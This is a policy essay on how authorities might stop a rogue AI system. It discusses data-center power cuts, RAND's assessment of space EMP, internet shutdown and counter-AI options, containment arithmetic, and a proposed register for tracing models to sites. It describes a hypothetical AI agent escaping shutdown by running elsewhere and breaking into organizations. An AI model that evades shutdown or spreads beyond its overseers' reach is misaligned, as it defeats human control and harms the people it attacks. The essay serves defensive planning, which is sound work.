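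*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why this problem is likely to grow. Engineers try to design services without a single point of failure, so that losing one machine or building does no harm. Stopping such a service requires finding every place that keeps it running and acting at each one. People who depend on the service may also resist, because the shutdown would hurt them. According to the essay, faster ways to shut down data centers probably wouldn't help much against an AI system that gained power very rapidly, and would be at most "a minor palliative."

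A power cut is also unlikely to stop an AI system that can run elsewhere before officials act.

### RAND's assessment of global options

If an AI system had spread around the world, officials might consider much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, compares three that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. It assumes an imminent and catastrophic threat to humanity and the US government, and concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable.

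The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse about tenfold, so the machines in a data center might survive while the public lost its electricity. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

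The US government could also try to shut down the internet. One way would be to disable the root servers, which the system that translates website names into numerical addresses depends on. They are run by 12 organizations, nine of them in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the records, and an AI system might use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would be harder still, because it has more than 1,500 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

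The remaining option is to fight the system with other AI. One kind of program would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue system needed. Another would search for copies of the system and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools relatively more likely to work but highly speculative. A program that humans can control might be too constrained to win, and a more independent one might become dangerous itself.

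Vermeer excluded power cuts at data centers from the comparison because they lack global reach, so these findings are not evidence against such cuts. He suggests that where officials can identify specific targets, cutting power to a group of data centers or a region might be better than an electromagnetic pulse. He also told USA Today that stopping AI in a single building or data center "could be trivially easy." That may be true, but only after a government has found the building, obtained authority to act and dealt with the backup power.

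### Whether a partial stop buys time

Supporters of site shutdowns can reply that even a partial stop gives people time to respond. If an agent runs at three sites and officials can stop only one, they may still slow the attack while hospitals change passwords and restore their systems.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, which halts an incident, from neutralization, which removes the threat. Containment gives people time to neutralize the threat. If officials lift it before anyone has done so, they face the same threat again.

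Suppose 400 organizations are vulnerable, the agent breaks into 10 a day, and defenders secure 50 a day. Officials can interfere with the agent for three days, and then it returns to full speed.

| What happens in the three days | Organizations the agent eventually breaks into |
|---|---|
| Nothing stops the agent | 67 |
| A partial stop halves its speed | 54 |
| A complete stop | 42 |
| A complete stop, but defenders never secure anyone | 400 |

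The partial stop spares 13 organizations, about half as many as the complete stop. That might well justify switching off one tenant, but probably not a 100-megawatt site full of other companies' machines. In the last row, the stop only postpones the damage.

A stop can also make the defenders' work harder. Cutting power erases a computer's working memory, which may hold evidence of what the agent was doing and which credentials it had. Disconnecting the racks from the network while leaving them powered would preserve that evidence, but staff would have to find every connection. Either method could also interrupt services at the site that some defenders rely on.

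Acting quickly matters most at the start of an incident, before the agent has many victims. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI adopted a rule that staff who receive a serious alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own claim about an attack it had already studied. If it is right, a pause by the developer could have prevented the breach, and no later power cut could have been as effective.

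Preparation can make officials more willing to act early. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorize a shutdown if they know the harm to everyone else will be manageable. For a data center, that would mean checking beforehand that the hospitals and banks that use it can run their systems from another site.

### A register and a tracing test

A confidential register could show which data centers run frontier models and which support critical services. Declarations made at grid connection would supply part of this information, but only for the largest sites. Colocation operators could list their tenants and the rooms each occupies, and hospitals and banks could report which sites they depend on and how long they can manage without them.

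For licensed models, developers could supply the most valuable part. A developer that licenses its weights already knows who has them and could require each customer to report where it runs them. In the leased-space case, such reports would have given officials the address of the colocation site as soon as they suspected that developer's model. Reporting would not help with openly published weights, which anyone can download.

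Such a register would also be a useful list of targets for spies and criminals, so officials would have to guard it closely. It would soon go out of date if it tracked individual servers, because cloud companies can move work between machines in minutes. Tenants and rooms change less often. An emergency telephone number for each operator might be as useful as the rest of the entry.

Before requiring every site to register, a government could test whether the information helps. With the companies' consent, it could choose 20 harmless deployments and give investigators only an internet address for each. The investigators would use the register for ten and work without it for the other ten. Observers would record how long each search took, whether it ended at the right racks, and how many other customers would have lost service if officials had cut off the whole site.

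California might be a good place to try this. On September 18, 2026, Governor Newsom ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and consider kill switches for advanced systems, according to *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (The Indian Express, 2026). If investigators with the register found the right tenant within an hour, officials would seldom need to cut off a whole site unless its operator refused to help. If they still needed several days, the authority to cut off sites would be of little use at the start of an emergency, because nobody could tell the utility which site to disconnect.
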